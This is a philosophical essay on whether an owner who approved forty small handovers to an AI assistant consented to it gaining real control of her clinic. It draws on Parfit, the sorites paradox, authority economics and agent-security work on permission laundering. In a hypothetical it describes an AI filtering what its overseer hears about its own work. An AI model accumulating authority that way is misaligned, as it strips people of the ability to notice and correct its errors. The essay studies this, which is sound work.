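The invoice problem is familiar to engineers who build AI agents. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads a confidential document, summarises it and sends the summary outside the organisation. The agent passes the permission check for every tool it uses, yet the confidential information still gets out. The paper calls this permission laundering. Its remedy is to give each piece of data a record of where it may go. When the agent combines data, the result may go only where every piece was allowed to go, so data can lose permissions along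 the way but never gain any. This closely resembles the condition that using all forty powers together must fall within the scope of each of the owner's forty consents.

*ToolGuardian* (2026) reports that checking single actions was the easier part of securing an agent. All three versions of its system could check them if they had the relevant facts. Without its rules about combinations, the system still judged single actions correctly but allowed combinations it should have blocked. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, sets out seven requirements for controlling what agents may do and singles out limits on accumulated authority as still unmet.

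Jiang and colleagues limit their claims to movements of data that their software can detect. Their method might stop a document from leaking, but the clinic's total also has features other than data going to the wrong place.

Together, the handovers give the assistant control over what the owner sees. If choosing which matters reach her (35) had been the only handover, the assistant would have sorted news about other people's work, and those people could have gone to her directly. With the other handovers in place, it sorts news about its own work. This can matter even if it hides nothing on purpose. If it wrongly rates a supplier as reliable, it will order from that supplier (15), pay the bills (22) and see no reason to tell her about any of it.

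The total also leaves nobody able to take the work back. The owner or a receptionist could cover any one of the forty jobs for a while, but the people who used to do all of them have left or forgotten how. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that people who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, options for replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The owner still has the legal right to end the contract, but her ability to replace the assistant depends partly on the local job market. If she could hire a good manager and two clerks next month, the same forty handovers would leave her in a much stronger position. So the total's features depend partly on circumstances other than the handovers.

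The total is still just the forty powers, as the company might answer, but their arrangement matters. Van Eemeren and Garssen point out that the same number of triangles can form a larger triangle or a rectangle. A second clinic could hand over the same forty kinds of decision to forty programs from different companies, none of which has access to the others' work. A forger would then have to get a fake invoice past two programs with different weaknesses, and the program that sorts the owner's news would have no part in the work it reports on. The second clinic's owner would keep more control despite handing over the same decisions.

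The company can fairly point out that all forty descriptions named the same assistant, so the owner could have worked out some of these consequences, and perhaps should have. But the company was better placed to know what happens when one system does two jobs that used to check each other.

### When two lawful arrangements are unlawful together

American judges have had to decide whether two arrangements that are lawful separately can be unlawful together. The cases below concern constitutional limits on government, not consent, so they don't establish what the clinic's owner permitted. But they offer a way to decide which powers to count together.

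In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Only the Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members, and only for good cause. The Court assumed that the President could remove the commissioners only for good cause. It held that the two layers of protection together were unlawful, even if each was lawful alone, because they left the President with no real authority over the board.

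Fifteen years later, in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court refused to extend this reasoning to two delegations of power. A 1996 law makes telecommunications companies pay into a fund that subsidises services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate, using forecasts from a private non-profit company. The challengers argued that Congress had given too much power to the FCC and that the FCC had given too much to the company. An appeals court had ruled that the combination was unconstitutional even if neither delegation was unconstitutional on its own.

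The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that the two layers in the 2010 case both limited the President's power to remove officials, and that each made the other's effect worse. But the two rules about delegation guard against different things. One forbids Congress to let an agency make laws, and the other forbids the government to let private bodies govern. Because they "do not operate on the same axis", coming close to breaking one doesn't bring anybody closer to breaking the other. An agency that only carries out the law is still doing so when it takes advice from a company that only gives advice.

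This reasoning is about legal rules, but harms can compound even where the rules do not. Someone who drives just under the speed limit with a blood alcohol level just under the legal maximum breaks neither rule, but the alcohol makes the speed more dangerous. So for the clinic, it makes sense to define an axis by what the owner stands to lose. Two handovers share an axis if both weaken the same means of keeping control of her business.

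Email (8) and bill-paying (22) share an axis because each removes one of two checks on the same invoices. Choosing which matters reach the owner (35) shares an axis with almost every other handover, since she can't correct a mistake she never hears about. The diary (1) and supplies (15) don't appear to share an axis, so the company can reasonably treat its separate permissions for those two as consent to both together.

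A few handovers that all weaken the owner's ability to notice and correct mistakes could account for most of her loss of control, and the company could have spotted those without examining all 780 pairs. She might prefer to say that all forty handovers lie on a single axis, control of the clinic, but she doesn't need that claim. The company would object that this axis is too broad, and the Supreme Court warned that the two delegation rules would share an axis only if someone defined it "impossibly broadly". Every handover takes some decision away from her, so on the broad definition even the diary and the supplies would compound each other.

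Another part of the opinion might help the company. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the forecasts. The Court answered that it was enough for the forecasts to need the agency's approval before taking effect, however freely the agency gave it. By that standard, an owner who signed every payment without reading it would still be in charge of payments. But since handover 22, the clinic's owner hasn't had to sign for bills under 500 dollars.

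Consent also differs from these constitutional limits because the owner is free to give up control of her clinic, whereas a President can't make an unconstitutional arrangement lawful by agreeing to it. If several handovers share an axis, she had something to give up beyond the forty separate tasks, but that doesn't settle whether she gave it up.

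## Handovers whose effect is too small to notice

Many of the forty handovers made no noticeable difference to who ran the clinic. The owner was in charge the day before the assistant took over ordering supplies (15), and she seemed just as much in charge the day after. If the company can say this about nearly every handover, it is hard to see which one she could complain about. Philosophers have studied the same puzzle in cases where many people each do something that seems harmless and together do great harm.

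### Parfit's torturers and his drops of water

The best-known cases come from "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One mistake is to ignore effects too small for anyone to perceive. Another, which Petersson explains in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, is to consider only what a single act brings about by itself when judging it by its consequences.

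In what Parfit calls the Bad Old Days, each torturer turned a switch on his own victim's machine many times. No single turn made the pain perceptibly worse, but together the turns caused severe pain. Then the torturers changed their method, and each now presses a button that turns the switch once on every victim's machine. The New Statesman retells the case with a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, so each machine still gets a thousand turns and each victim suffers as much as before. But every torturer can now truthfully say that he made nobody's pain perceptibly worse. If imperceptible effects don't count, none of these Harmless Torturers does anything wrong, which Parfit finds absurd.

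The Drops of Water has the same structure but concerns a benefit. Ten thousand wounded men lie in the desert, suffering from thirst, and each of ten thousand helpers has a pint of water. The helpers can pour their pints into a cart, which will go out to the men and share the water equally among them. Each pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, or about a drop, and no man would notice one drop more or less. But if every helper keeps his pint for that reason, the men get nothing.

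Parfit gave two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. The first is that pain may get worse without the sufferer noticing. If so, each torturer adds a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand people, and these amounts add up. The second is that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. This explanation works even if a single turn of the switch adds no pain.

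He later decided that he didn't need the second explanation. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and argued that the effects of single acts are enough to explain the wrong. In one of the draft's examples, a torturer's nephew visits during a holiday and presses a button for fun. Nobody else presses one that day, but he adds exactly as much to each victim's machine as a torturer does on a working day. Parfit thinks the nephew acts wrongly, though many people think he doesn't. He asks us to imagine that the machines were already half on. Surely it makes no difference to the nephew's act whether other torturers or a flash of lightning turned them up. Parfit also thought it was hard to say who belongs to a harmful group without counting only the people whose own acts have some real effect, however small. If only those people count, their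 single acts already explain the wrong.

If we judge acts by the set they belong to, the clinic's owner might criticise handover 1, the diary, because of the thirty-nine handovers that followed it, but if we judge each act separately, she can criticise it only if it took away a little of her control by itself.

### The self-torturer

Parfit's cases involve many agents, whereas one owner made all forty handovers. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, described a closer match. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. At the start of each week he may try any settings he likes, and then the dial returns to where it was. He can leave it there or advance it by one. Each advance earns him $10,000, but he can never turn the dial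 back.

Advancing looks sensible in any given week, because he gets $10,000 for a change he can't feel. But if he reasons this way every week, he will reach setting 1,000 with $10 million and pain so bad that he would return all the money to go back to 0. He prefers each setting to the one before it but also prefers the first to the last, so his preferences are circular. Quinn argued that he should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and stick to it, even though he will want to take one more step when he gets there. Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn as writing that "most of us are like him in one way or another."

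The time that each handover saves the owner is like the $10,000 in the puzzle. She can legally turn back, although replacing the assistant becomes harder as she hands over more. The comparison holds even though she could see some change at every handover, because the puzzle works just as well if each setting is noticeably but only slightly more painful than the last.

A bigger difference is that the self-torturer can try the dial at 1,000 in the first week, so he knows how that setting feels. The owner never had a trial week when the assistant held all forty powers, or a later week when it held none.

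Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe a version of the self-torturer who forgets his earlier choices, believes with good reason that his pain comes from an accident, and has no reason to expect another offer. He seems reasonable every week, even if he ends up in agony. Quinn's original self-torturer faces the same choices but does not seem reasonable if he ends up there. The owner is somewhere between the two, because she remembered the earlier handovers but read each description as if the new task were the only thing she had to decide.

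### Whether some step must make a difference

Shelly Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that Parfit's torturers can't all be harmless. Suppose a thousand switches are turned on one by one, and at each stage we ask the victim whether he is in pain. He says no when all the switches are off and yes when all are on. If every stage felt exactly like the one before it, he would still be saying no at the end, so at least one switch must change how he feels. The change may be very slight. For example, he might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Kagan thinks people overlook such changes because they compare each stage only with its neighbour, when comparing both with the starting point might reveal the difference.

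If some acts do make a difference, Kagan can appeal to expected harm, which is the size of a possible harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases have no effect on how many chickens a farm raises, but about one in 25 leads to an order for 25 more. Each purchase therefore has a 1 in 25 chance of making 25 chickens suffer, so its expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken for every customer.

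Nefsky, who calls this difficulty the Problem of Collective Harm, replied to Kagan in 2011. Barnett sets out Nefsky's reply in *No Free Lunch*, using the thirsty men. If Kagan's argument is about how much someone suffers, it has the form of a sorites, the old puzzle about how a man can go bald if losing one hair never makes anyone bald. Not everyone concludes from that puzzle that one particular hair makes the difference, so Kagan can't simply assume that one particular switch does. If the argument is instead about what the victim says, his answer must change at some point, but that needn't reflect a change in what he feels. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, judges that Nefsky exposes serious shortcomings in Kagan's argument without showing that its conclusion is false.

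Barnett defends a similar conclusion with an example that avoids both objections. Ten thousand thirsty travellers stand on a staircase, one on each step. The canteen on the first step holds one drop, the second holds two, and so on up to a full pint at the top. Before anyone drinks, the traveller at the bottom suggests that she move to the top while everyone else moves down one step. If a single drop never affects anyone's suffering, the others lose nothing that matters and she gains almost a pint, so total suffering falls. But each step still has one traveller and the same canteen. If all the travellers feel thirst in the same way, rearranging them can't reduce their total suffering. So a drop must sometimes matter.

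I find this more convincing than Kagan's argument because it doesn't depend on what anyone would report. Carlson, Jedenheim Edling and Johansson, in *The Significance of Tiny Contributions*, show how to strengthen it. They also derive a more general principle from the same idea, that if A suffers exactly as much as B, and B exactly as much as C, then A suffers exactly as much as C. That would rule out a chain of equally painful stages that starts with comfort and ends with agony. But they suggest how Barnett's opponents could resist, and one could also hold that for many drops there is no fact about whether they make a difference.

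Part of this dispute doesn't apply to the clinic. It makes sense to say that the owner lost some control without noticing, because control depends on what would happen if she tried to change something, and she may not have tried for months. It is strange, though, to say that someone's pain got worse although it feels the same, since pain is bad because of how it feels.

We can also check the owner's forty judgments against each other. Let *V*(*k*) be how well off she is after *k* handovers. Then

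*V*(40) − *V*(0) = [*V*(1) − *V*(0)] + [*V*(2) − *V*(1)] + … + [*V*(40) − *V*(39)].

If she is worse off after forty handovers than she was with none, the left side is negative, so at least one bracket on the right must be negative too. She must therefore have been wrong at least once in the forty times she judged that the next handover would leave her no worse off. This argument avoids the additive fallacy because each bracket measures a handover with all the earlier ones already in place, but it assumes that each stage has a definite value for her. The self-torturer's circular preferences violate that assumption, which is why Quinn thought they posed a problem for the usual theory of rational choice.

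### A fortieth of the loss

Suppose that exactly one of the forty handovers tips control of the clinic to the assistant, and the owner has no idea which one. Suppose also that losing control would be as bad for her as losing $200,000. Each handover then has a 1 in 40 chance of costing her that much, so its expected cost is

$200,000 ÷ 40 = $5,000.

Each handover is worth its share of the risk if it saves her $6,000 worth of time, but not if it saves $4,000. The totals lead to the same conclusion, since forty savings of $6,000 come to $240,000, more than the loss, and forty savings of $4,000 come to $160,000, less than the loss. In general, if each of *n* handovers saves *b* and the loss is *L*, then *b* is greater than *L*/*n* exactly when *nb* is greater than *L*. So an owner who counted a share of the loss against each handover could consider one step at a time and still reach the right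 answer about all forty. As far as anyone can tell, the clinic's owner didn't count any of the loss against any handover.

Perhaps control passes to the AI once there are enough handovers, whichever ones they are. If thirty were enough and she made forty, refusing any one of them would have changed nothing, because thirty-nine would still have been enough. Kagan makes the same point about buying chickens. If shoppers buy 67 in a day, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have if they had bought 66. A single handover then makes a difference only if she made exactly the number needed. If the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 40, the chance that it is forty is 1 in 40, so the expected cost of a handover is again $5,000.

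These figures also assume that she can't tell whether she has already lost control. If she could see before each handover that she was still in charge, the chance of losing control at the next one would rise from 1 in 40 at the first to 1 in 21 at the twentieth, and the fortieth would be certain to end her control. An owner who kept checking would therefore have a stronger reason to refuse as she went on, even if the later tasks were no more important than the earlier ones.

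Kagan accepts that special information can remove the expected harm. A shopper who knew that the other customers would buy exactly 66 chickens could buy the 67th without causing suffering. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, discusses Nefsky's related worry that a shop or supplier may have such a large buffer that a shopper can be fairly confident of being nowhere near the point at which one purchase matters.

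The clinic had a buffer too. While the receptionist still worked there and knew the job, handing over the diary was very unlikely to make the owner lose control. The handovers that weakened the owner's ability to notice and correct mistakes were more likely to do that. If only the email (8), the bills (22), the job applicants (29), the choice of which matters reach her (35) and the budget (40) could have caused the loss of control, and each was equally likely to do so, then each has an expected cost of $40,000 and the other thirty-five have none. Equal shares of $5,000 make sense for someone who knows nothing about how the tasks fit together, but the company did know something about that.

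Nefsky also points out that in some cases an act has a substantial chance of making a difference, but only a tiny one. When a thousand people each flip a switch on one victim's machine, each is responsible for about a thousandth of one person's pain, which seems too little to explain why flipping the switch is seriously wrong. Parfit's torturers don't have this excuse, because each affects a thousand victims. At the clinic, each handover mainly affects one person, who loses a fraction of her control, so taken alone it isn't serious. But the same owner loses all forty fractions, and a single company asked for all of them. In this respect the company is more like a torturer in the Bad Old Days, who turned one victim's switch again and again and whom anyone would judge for all the turns together.

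### Projects that require stopping somewhere

The owner presumably wanted to go on running her own clinic. This aim is vague, since nobody can say exactly how many decisions she must make herself to be the one running it. Tenenbaum and Raffman think we can't pursue such aims by asking whether each step is worth taking. Someone writing a book can nearly always read one more newspaper article and still finish the book, but if she reads an article every time this is true, she will never finish.

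They conclude that a vague project makes a demand on the whole period, not on any particular moment. The writer must write enough overall, but at any given moment she may write even if reading the paper would be the better choice taken by itself. A pattern of choices can therefore be irrational even though no single choice in it is. They call this top-down irrationality. The self-torturer must stop before the pain becomes unacceptable, but he may stop at any of many reasonable settings. He doesn't need a plan, and if he intended to stop at 25 but stops at 26, they see nothing irrational in that as long as 26 is still acceptable.

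On this view, the owner could have refused handover 23, for example, just because she wanted to keep running the clinic, without showing that anything was wrong with that handover. This is useful because a person who faces one good offer after another can feel she has no reason to turn down the next.

Tenenbaum and Raffman hold that a person may refuse an attractive step only if she knows that she will face a series of such choices and that accepting all of them would ruin her project. In their example, Barry, who has chronic back pain, is offered $100,000 for a single injection that will make his back worse by an amount he can't detect. They think he should take the money. When the owner handed over the diary, nothing suggested that thirty-nine more requests would follow, so her position was like Barry's. By the twentieth handover she had every reason to expect more. If she was at fault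 for not stopping, the fault lies mostly in the second year.

Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that none of this requires a new theory of rational choice. He takes an example from Richard Tuck, in which a shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a few stones, so he keeps putting off the work. Elson first supposes that a cairn takes exactly fifteen stones, at half an hour each. The cairn is worth 200 units to the shepherd, and he loses 4 units for each stone he moves because he misses some television. With ten hours left, he should watch television for two and a half hours and then build, gaining 200 − 60 = 140 units. If the number of stones in a cairn is vague, then so is the time when he has to start, but it is still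 false that waiting is always the better choice.

Elson thinks the same is true of the self-torturer. In his illustration, each setting brings money worth 5 units and increases the pain by about a third. The money outweighs the pain by the most at setting 10, and after setting 15 the self-torturer would have been better off never starting. Real preferences are less exact, so there is a range of best settings instead of a single one, and he should stop somewhere within it. Some turn of the dial then adds more pain than the money is worth, even if nobody can say which. Elson admits that this doesn't explain the version in which the self-torturer really can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings.

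In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), Chappell doubts that people have vague projects. He argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, so that less pain is always better, and that it would be odd to write a book with the goal of reaching some vague level of "good enough". The owner's interest in control may also be graded. If so, she had no threshold to avoid crossing, and each handover that took some control from her needed to be worth that loss.

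Elson's view implies that if the total is bad for the owner, at least one of her forty approvals was a mistake by her own standards. Tenenbaum and Raffman allow that none may have been. On either view, she should have stopped somewhere, and the total isn't a sensible choice just because each approval looked sensible.

### From harm to consent

She may still have consented to a total that is bad for her. Suppose a researcher wants to turn a dial that controls a volunteer's pain up a thousand times. Before each turn he asks for permission and truthfully says, "You won't notice this one." The volunteer agrees every time. If the volunteer feels the pain build up, could stop at any moment, and still says yes at setting 600 while plainly in pain, it is fair to say that he consented to that much pain. But if an anaesthetic hides the pain until the session is over, and the volunteer is in agony when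 it wears off, the researcher could hardly claim that the volunteer had agreed to the agony.

The clinic is closer to the version with the anaesthetic, because nothing made the owner notice the running total. The company could reply that she was free to list her handovers at any time, whereas the volunteer couldn't feel his pain. That is a fair reason to hold her partly responsible for not knowing the total, but it doesn't show that she knew it.

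Someone who judges a handover negligible compares the clinic after it with the clinic before it. The owner may have got this comparison right almost every time. But judging each of the forty handovers this way doesn't involve comparing the clinic after all of them with the clinic before any, so she could rightly find each one negligible without ever having considered their combined effect. The self-torturer can't say the same if he used his weekly trials, which let him compare his current setting with 0 before each advance.

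Parfit's draft suggests that we correct our weak response to small effects by imagining the same total effect concentrated in one place. He argues that the Harmless Torturers act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days, because the total effect on the victims is the same. For the clinic, we can imagine that the company asked for all forty powers on a single morning. The owner would lose the same amount of control, and it would be just as bad for her. But her consent would be very different, because she would have seen the whole list, and if she had said yes, she would have agreed to the total.

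We might judge consents by the set they belong to, as we judge acts under Parfit's original principle. A consent that is valid on its own could then fail because it is one of a set that together gives away something the person never agreed to give. This principle goes too far if it cancels every consent in the set, because the company would then have wronged the owner by keeping her diary in the first month, when it had no other powers and she was glad of the help.

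The 1988 draft contains a better model. Parfit came to think that a group can act wrongly, in the sense of failing to do what would in fact be best, even though none of its members does, just as several people can be strong together though each is weak. Similarly, each of the owner's consents could be valid even if she never consented to the set, as with the patient and the two drugs. Parfit's difficulty about who belongs to a group also applies to which handovers belong to the set. The set can't include every favour the owner ever asked of the assistant, so it should probably contain only the handovers that weakened her control.

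Parfit's case differs in an important way, because his torturers hurt people who never agreed to it, while the owner's approvals mainly affect herself. (Her staff and patients are a separate problem.) A person who makes a bad bargain may be foolish, but she doesn't do wrong in the way the torturers do, and foolish consent is often valid.

The company is the only remaining party whose acts we might judge as a set. It asked for all forty powers and benefited from having them. But whether it wronged her by taking them all depends on whether she permitted the set, and Parfit's principle doesn't settle that. The principle does rule out the simpler defence that the company did nothing she could object to because no single handover took her clinic away from her.

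## Whether some handover was the one that gave AI control

The owner ran the clinic at the start, and two years later the assistant ran most of it, so one of the handovers in between seems to have given it control. But nearly every handover looks too small to have done so. In *Vagueness*, Williams describes the general puzzle that a small change never seems to make the difference, yet big changes are "nothing but small changes chained together".

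The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) credits the first version of the puzzle to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC, and traces the name to *soros*, Greek for "heap". In the puzzle, one grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains are not a heap.

### The argument in both directions

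The clinic's version goes like this.

1. After one handover, the assistant does not control the clinic.
2. If it does not control the clinic after some number of handovers, it does not control it after one more.
3. So it does not control the clinic after forty.

Let *K*(*n*) mean that the assistant controls the clinic after *n* handovers. The argument starts from not-*K*(1) and applies the rule

if not-*K*(*n*), then not-*K*(*n* + 1)

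thirty-nine times to reach not-*K*(40). The company would welcome this conclusion, because an assistant that doesn't control the clinic never needed permission to control it.

The owner can run the argument backwards. After forty handovers, the assistant controls the clinic. If it controls the clinic after some number of handovers, it already controlled it after one fewer. So it controlled the clinic after the first handover, when it only kept the diary. In symbols, she starts from *K*(40), applies the rule "if *K*(*n* + 1), then *K*(*n*)" thirty-nine times, and reaches *K*(1).

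The two arguments have the same form and the same main premise. Both rules mean that no single handover gives the assistant control of a clinic it didn't already control. If the company can rely on this premise, so can the owner. Anyone who accepts it contradicts themselves if they also believe that the assistant was not in control after the diary handover but was in control after the budget handover.

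The premise is weaker for the clinic than for wheat, because a sorites series needs neighbours that barely differ, and the clinic's forty handovers are few and uneven. Handover 35, when the assistant began choosing which matters reached the owner, may have changed a lot at once, so someone could say that control passed then. But if the assistant had first held back only advertisements, a week later suppliers' newsletters, then minor complaints, and so on through a hundred kinds of message, it would be as hard as with wheat to say which of the hundred steps gave it control.

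### What "control" means

The owner can still end the contract, so in one sense she never lost control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always reverse a subordinate's decision. But if the subordinate knows much more than she does, and their aims aren't too far apart, she does better to approve whatever he proposes, which gives him real authority without formal authority.

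In their model, the boss learns enough to judge a set of projects for herself with probability *E*, and the subordinate does so with probability *e*. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only he is informed, she approves his choice. So he effectively makes the decision with probability

(1 − *E*) × *e*.

Suppose the clinic's assistant is well informed about 90% of decisions. In the early months the owner looks into 80% of them herself, so the assistant effectively makes 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. Two years later she is busy elsewhere and looks into only 10%, so the assistant effectively makes 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. She keeps the same right to overrule it throughout. Real authority can therefore shift mostly from the owner to the assistant without there being a particular moment when it transfers.

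Formal authority comes in degrees too. A contract can give an agent the right to make some decisions and leave the rest to the principal. Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, in which the agent acts without asking and the principal can intervene afterwards at a cost. If reversing one of the assistant's decisions costs the owner $300 in time and trouble, she will reverse a $1,000 mistake but live with a $100 one. If the cost rises to $2,000 because nobody else remembers how to do the work, she will live with both, although she still has the right to reverse either.

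The owner complains that the assistant decides most of what happens at the clinic, which is a complaint about real authority, not about losing the legal right to have the last word. If "control" meant that legal right, the puzzle would disappear, because the assistant wouldn't control the clinic even after forty handovers, but the definition wouldn't address her complaint.

*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies the same distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers still sign off on every decision. Park also compared one model before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model towards chosen values. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. Businesses that rent such a model can't remove these limits by writing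 better instructions. So some of the real authority the owner lost may have gone to the company or the model's developer.

### Four theories of the missing line

Most philosophers who study vagueness think something is wrong with the second premise, but they disagree about what. Their answers have different consequences for what the owner consented to.

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can find. On this view, one handover did give the assistant control, perhaps the 27th. Williamson thinks that people's use of a word fixes its boundary, but in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. A correct judgement close to the boundary is correct only by luck, because the same judgement would be wrong in a very slightly different case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the theory's defenders grant that it is intuitively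 implausible.

If epistemicism is true, the owner approved the handover that gave the assistant control, since she approved all of them. But neither she nor the company could have known which one it was, so neither could have understood her approval of it as consent to a change of control. If taking control of a business needs special permission, epistemicism would also imply that the company wronged her at, say, handover 27 but not at 26, although the two hardly differ.

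Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, reports two worries about such boundaries in morality. We tend to think there is a huge difference between a permissible act and an impermissible one, and we may have to think less of that difference if a microscopic change can turn one into the other. Some philosophers also argue that moral facts must be knowable if they are to guide action. The company could fairly say that nobody can be obliged to stop at a line they can't see, but it would still have good reason to stop well short of where the line might be.

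Supervaluationists think that we have never settled exactly what "control" means. We could say that the assistant controls the clinic once it makes more than half of the decisions, spends more than half of the money, or chooses more than half of what the owner hears about. Suppose these definitions put the change at handovers 21, 29 and 35. For supervaluationists, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise. "Some handover gave the assistant control" is then true, because it is true on all three definitions. "Handover 29 gave the assistant control" is neither true nor false, because it is true on only one of them. Critics find it odd that a "some" statement could be true when it isn't true of any particular handover.

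The owner approved every handover, including 21, 29 and 35, so on every definition she approved the one that gave the assistant control. The company can use this to argue that she consented to the transfer of control. But she approved that handover as a task, not as a transfer of control. Similarly, someone who doesn't know that her neighbour is the mayor can agree to lunch with her neighbour without agreeing to lunch with the mayor.

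On degree theories, a statement can be partly true. Suppose the truth of "the assistant does not control the clinic" falls from 1 after the first handover to 0 after the fortieth, in thirty-nine equal steps. Under one standard rule, an if-then statement falls short of full truth by however much truth is lost between its first half and its second. Each step of the sorites is then true to degree

1 − 1/39 ≈ 0.97.

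The premise is tempting because every step is nearly true, but thirty-nine such steps can lead from a completely true claim to a completely false one.

Even if AI had only partial control for most of the two years, it seems more natural to say that the owner fully consented to forty small parts of the transfer than that she partially consented to AI control. Partial consent is a strange idea, because a hairdresser who cuts someone's hair either wrongs her or doesn't. Treating control as a matter of degree still leaves open the old question of whether the owner's forty permissions combine into permission for the whole transfer.

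It is also unclear where the numbers would come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we may be unable to say which of two reddish patches is redder if they differ in both hue and brightness. Degrees of control are hard to compare for the same reason. One clinic's assistant might handle all the money and tell the owner everything, while another clinic's assistant handles no money but decides what the owner hears. Neither clinic is obviously more under its assistant's control than the other.

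Contextualists hold that the line moves according to what the speaker is considering. Diana Raffman, for example, discusses someone who must give a verdict at every step of a series. Suppose a friend asks the owner after each handover whether she still runs the clinic. She says yes for a long time and then, perhaps after the 28th, she says no. Her view of the previous few stages changes at the same moment, so she would now say she had already stopped running the clinic by the 27th, although she said yes when asked then. She has gone from yes to no without ever treating two neighbouring stages differently at the same time.

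This fits the owner's step-by-step approvals. In the context of each approval, it was true that the new task wouldn't put the assistant in charge, and the company could truthfully have told her so forty times. When she looks back over two years, the context is different, and it is true that the assistant is in charge. Critics object that this explains only how people talk as they move along such a series, while the original puzzle is about whether the assistant is in charge of the clinic, however people describe it.

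### Why the missing line does not make the total minor

These theories disagree about the middle of the series but agree about its ends. An epistemicist puts the hidden line somewhere after the first handover and no later than the fortieth. On every definition a supervaluationist would accept, the assistant is not in control after it takes over the diary and is in control after it takes over the budget. For a degree theorist, the truth of "the assistant controls the clinic" rises from 0 to 1, and a contextualist's line moves but stays between the two ends. So even if no single handover transferred control, the company can't argue that control was never transferred. In a parallel example from Dougherty's survey, there is no exact millisecond at which a cat stops being a kitten, but nobody would mistake a newborn kitten for a fifteen-year-old cat.

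A few philosophers deny the difference. Peter Unger and Samuel Wheeler argued that vague words such as "heap" and "bald" apply to nothing, so even a million grains don't make a heap. If "control" also applies to nothing, then neither the assistant nor the owner ever controlled the clinic. To use this argument, the company would have to accept that the owner had never run her own business, which is implausible.

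### No occasion to ask

The missing line helps the company more in another way. The owner thinks somebody should have asked her before the assistant took control. But if no handover was the transfer of control, there was no particular moment to ask, and it is hard to see how the company could have had a duty to do so. "May the assistant take over your clinic?" would have been a bizarre way to introduce the 23rd small task, and just as bizarre for the 24th.

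This does show that the owner can't say why the company should have asked at one particular handover rather than one step earlier. But a request for consent doesn't have to coincide with the change it concerns. A surgeon asks for consent before an operation, and nobody needs to know which movement of the scalpel begins it. The company could have asked at the outset whether she wanted an assistant that might end up running the clinic, or in the second year whether she liked where things were heading.

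A duty can also exist without being tied to any particular occasion. A dealer who has taken a customer's money for a certain model of car owes her a car, even if he doesn't owe her any particular car on the lot. He can't keep her money and deliver nothing on the ground that he owes her no particular car.

In a later theory, Raffman holds that a vague word has several equally good stopping places. A competent speaker going down a list of ballerinas' ages from 60 might stop using "old" at 33, 32 or 31 and a half. Each choice would be arbitrary, but none would be a mistake. The company could likewise have paused to ask at any of several handovers, and the fact that another would have done as well doesn't justify never pausing.

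If the owner really had no opportunity to consent to the transfer, then she didn't consent to it while it was happening. The lack of opportunity might excuse the company for not asking, but it doesn't amount to her permission.

### Judges and vague lines

Courts have to rule on vague boundaries after the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* gives a sorites argument about careless driving. The argument is that a new tyre isn't bald, and losing one molecule of rubber never makes a tyre bald, so nobody can break the law by driving on bald tyres. Judges can't accept that conclusion, but they can't refuse to decide a hard case either.

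Suppose the owner's contract had required her agreement before the assistant took "substantial control" of the clinic, and she sued after thirty handovers. If the law does not settle whether those handovers amounted to substantial control, a judge who rules for her holds the company to a duty that it did not clearly have when it acted. Some legal philosophers think this conflicts with the rule of law. Ronald Dworkin avoided the problem by arguing that there is virtually always a right answer about people's legal rights. Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, argues that vagueness cannot be eliminated from law and leaves some of its requirements indeterminate. In *Vagueness in Law* (2000), he accepts that judges therefore cannot always decide cases by applying the law. He thinks judges have a separate duty to settle such disputes.

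The philosopher Roy Sorensen, an epistemicist, draws a harsher conclusion. Lanius sets out Sorensen's argument in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?* Some borderline cases are hard only because we lack information, and a judge can resolve them by finding out more. Others would stay unclear whatever anyone found out. When judges rule on cases of the second kind, they state as fact something that nobody can know, so Sorensen thinks they must be insincere. He also thinks this kind of vagueness does nothing useful in law.

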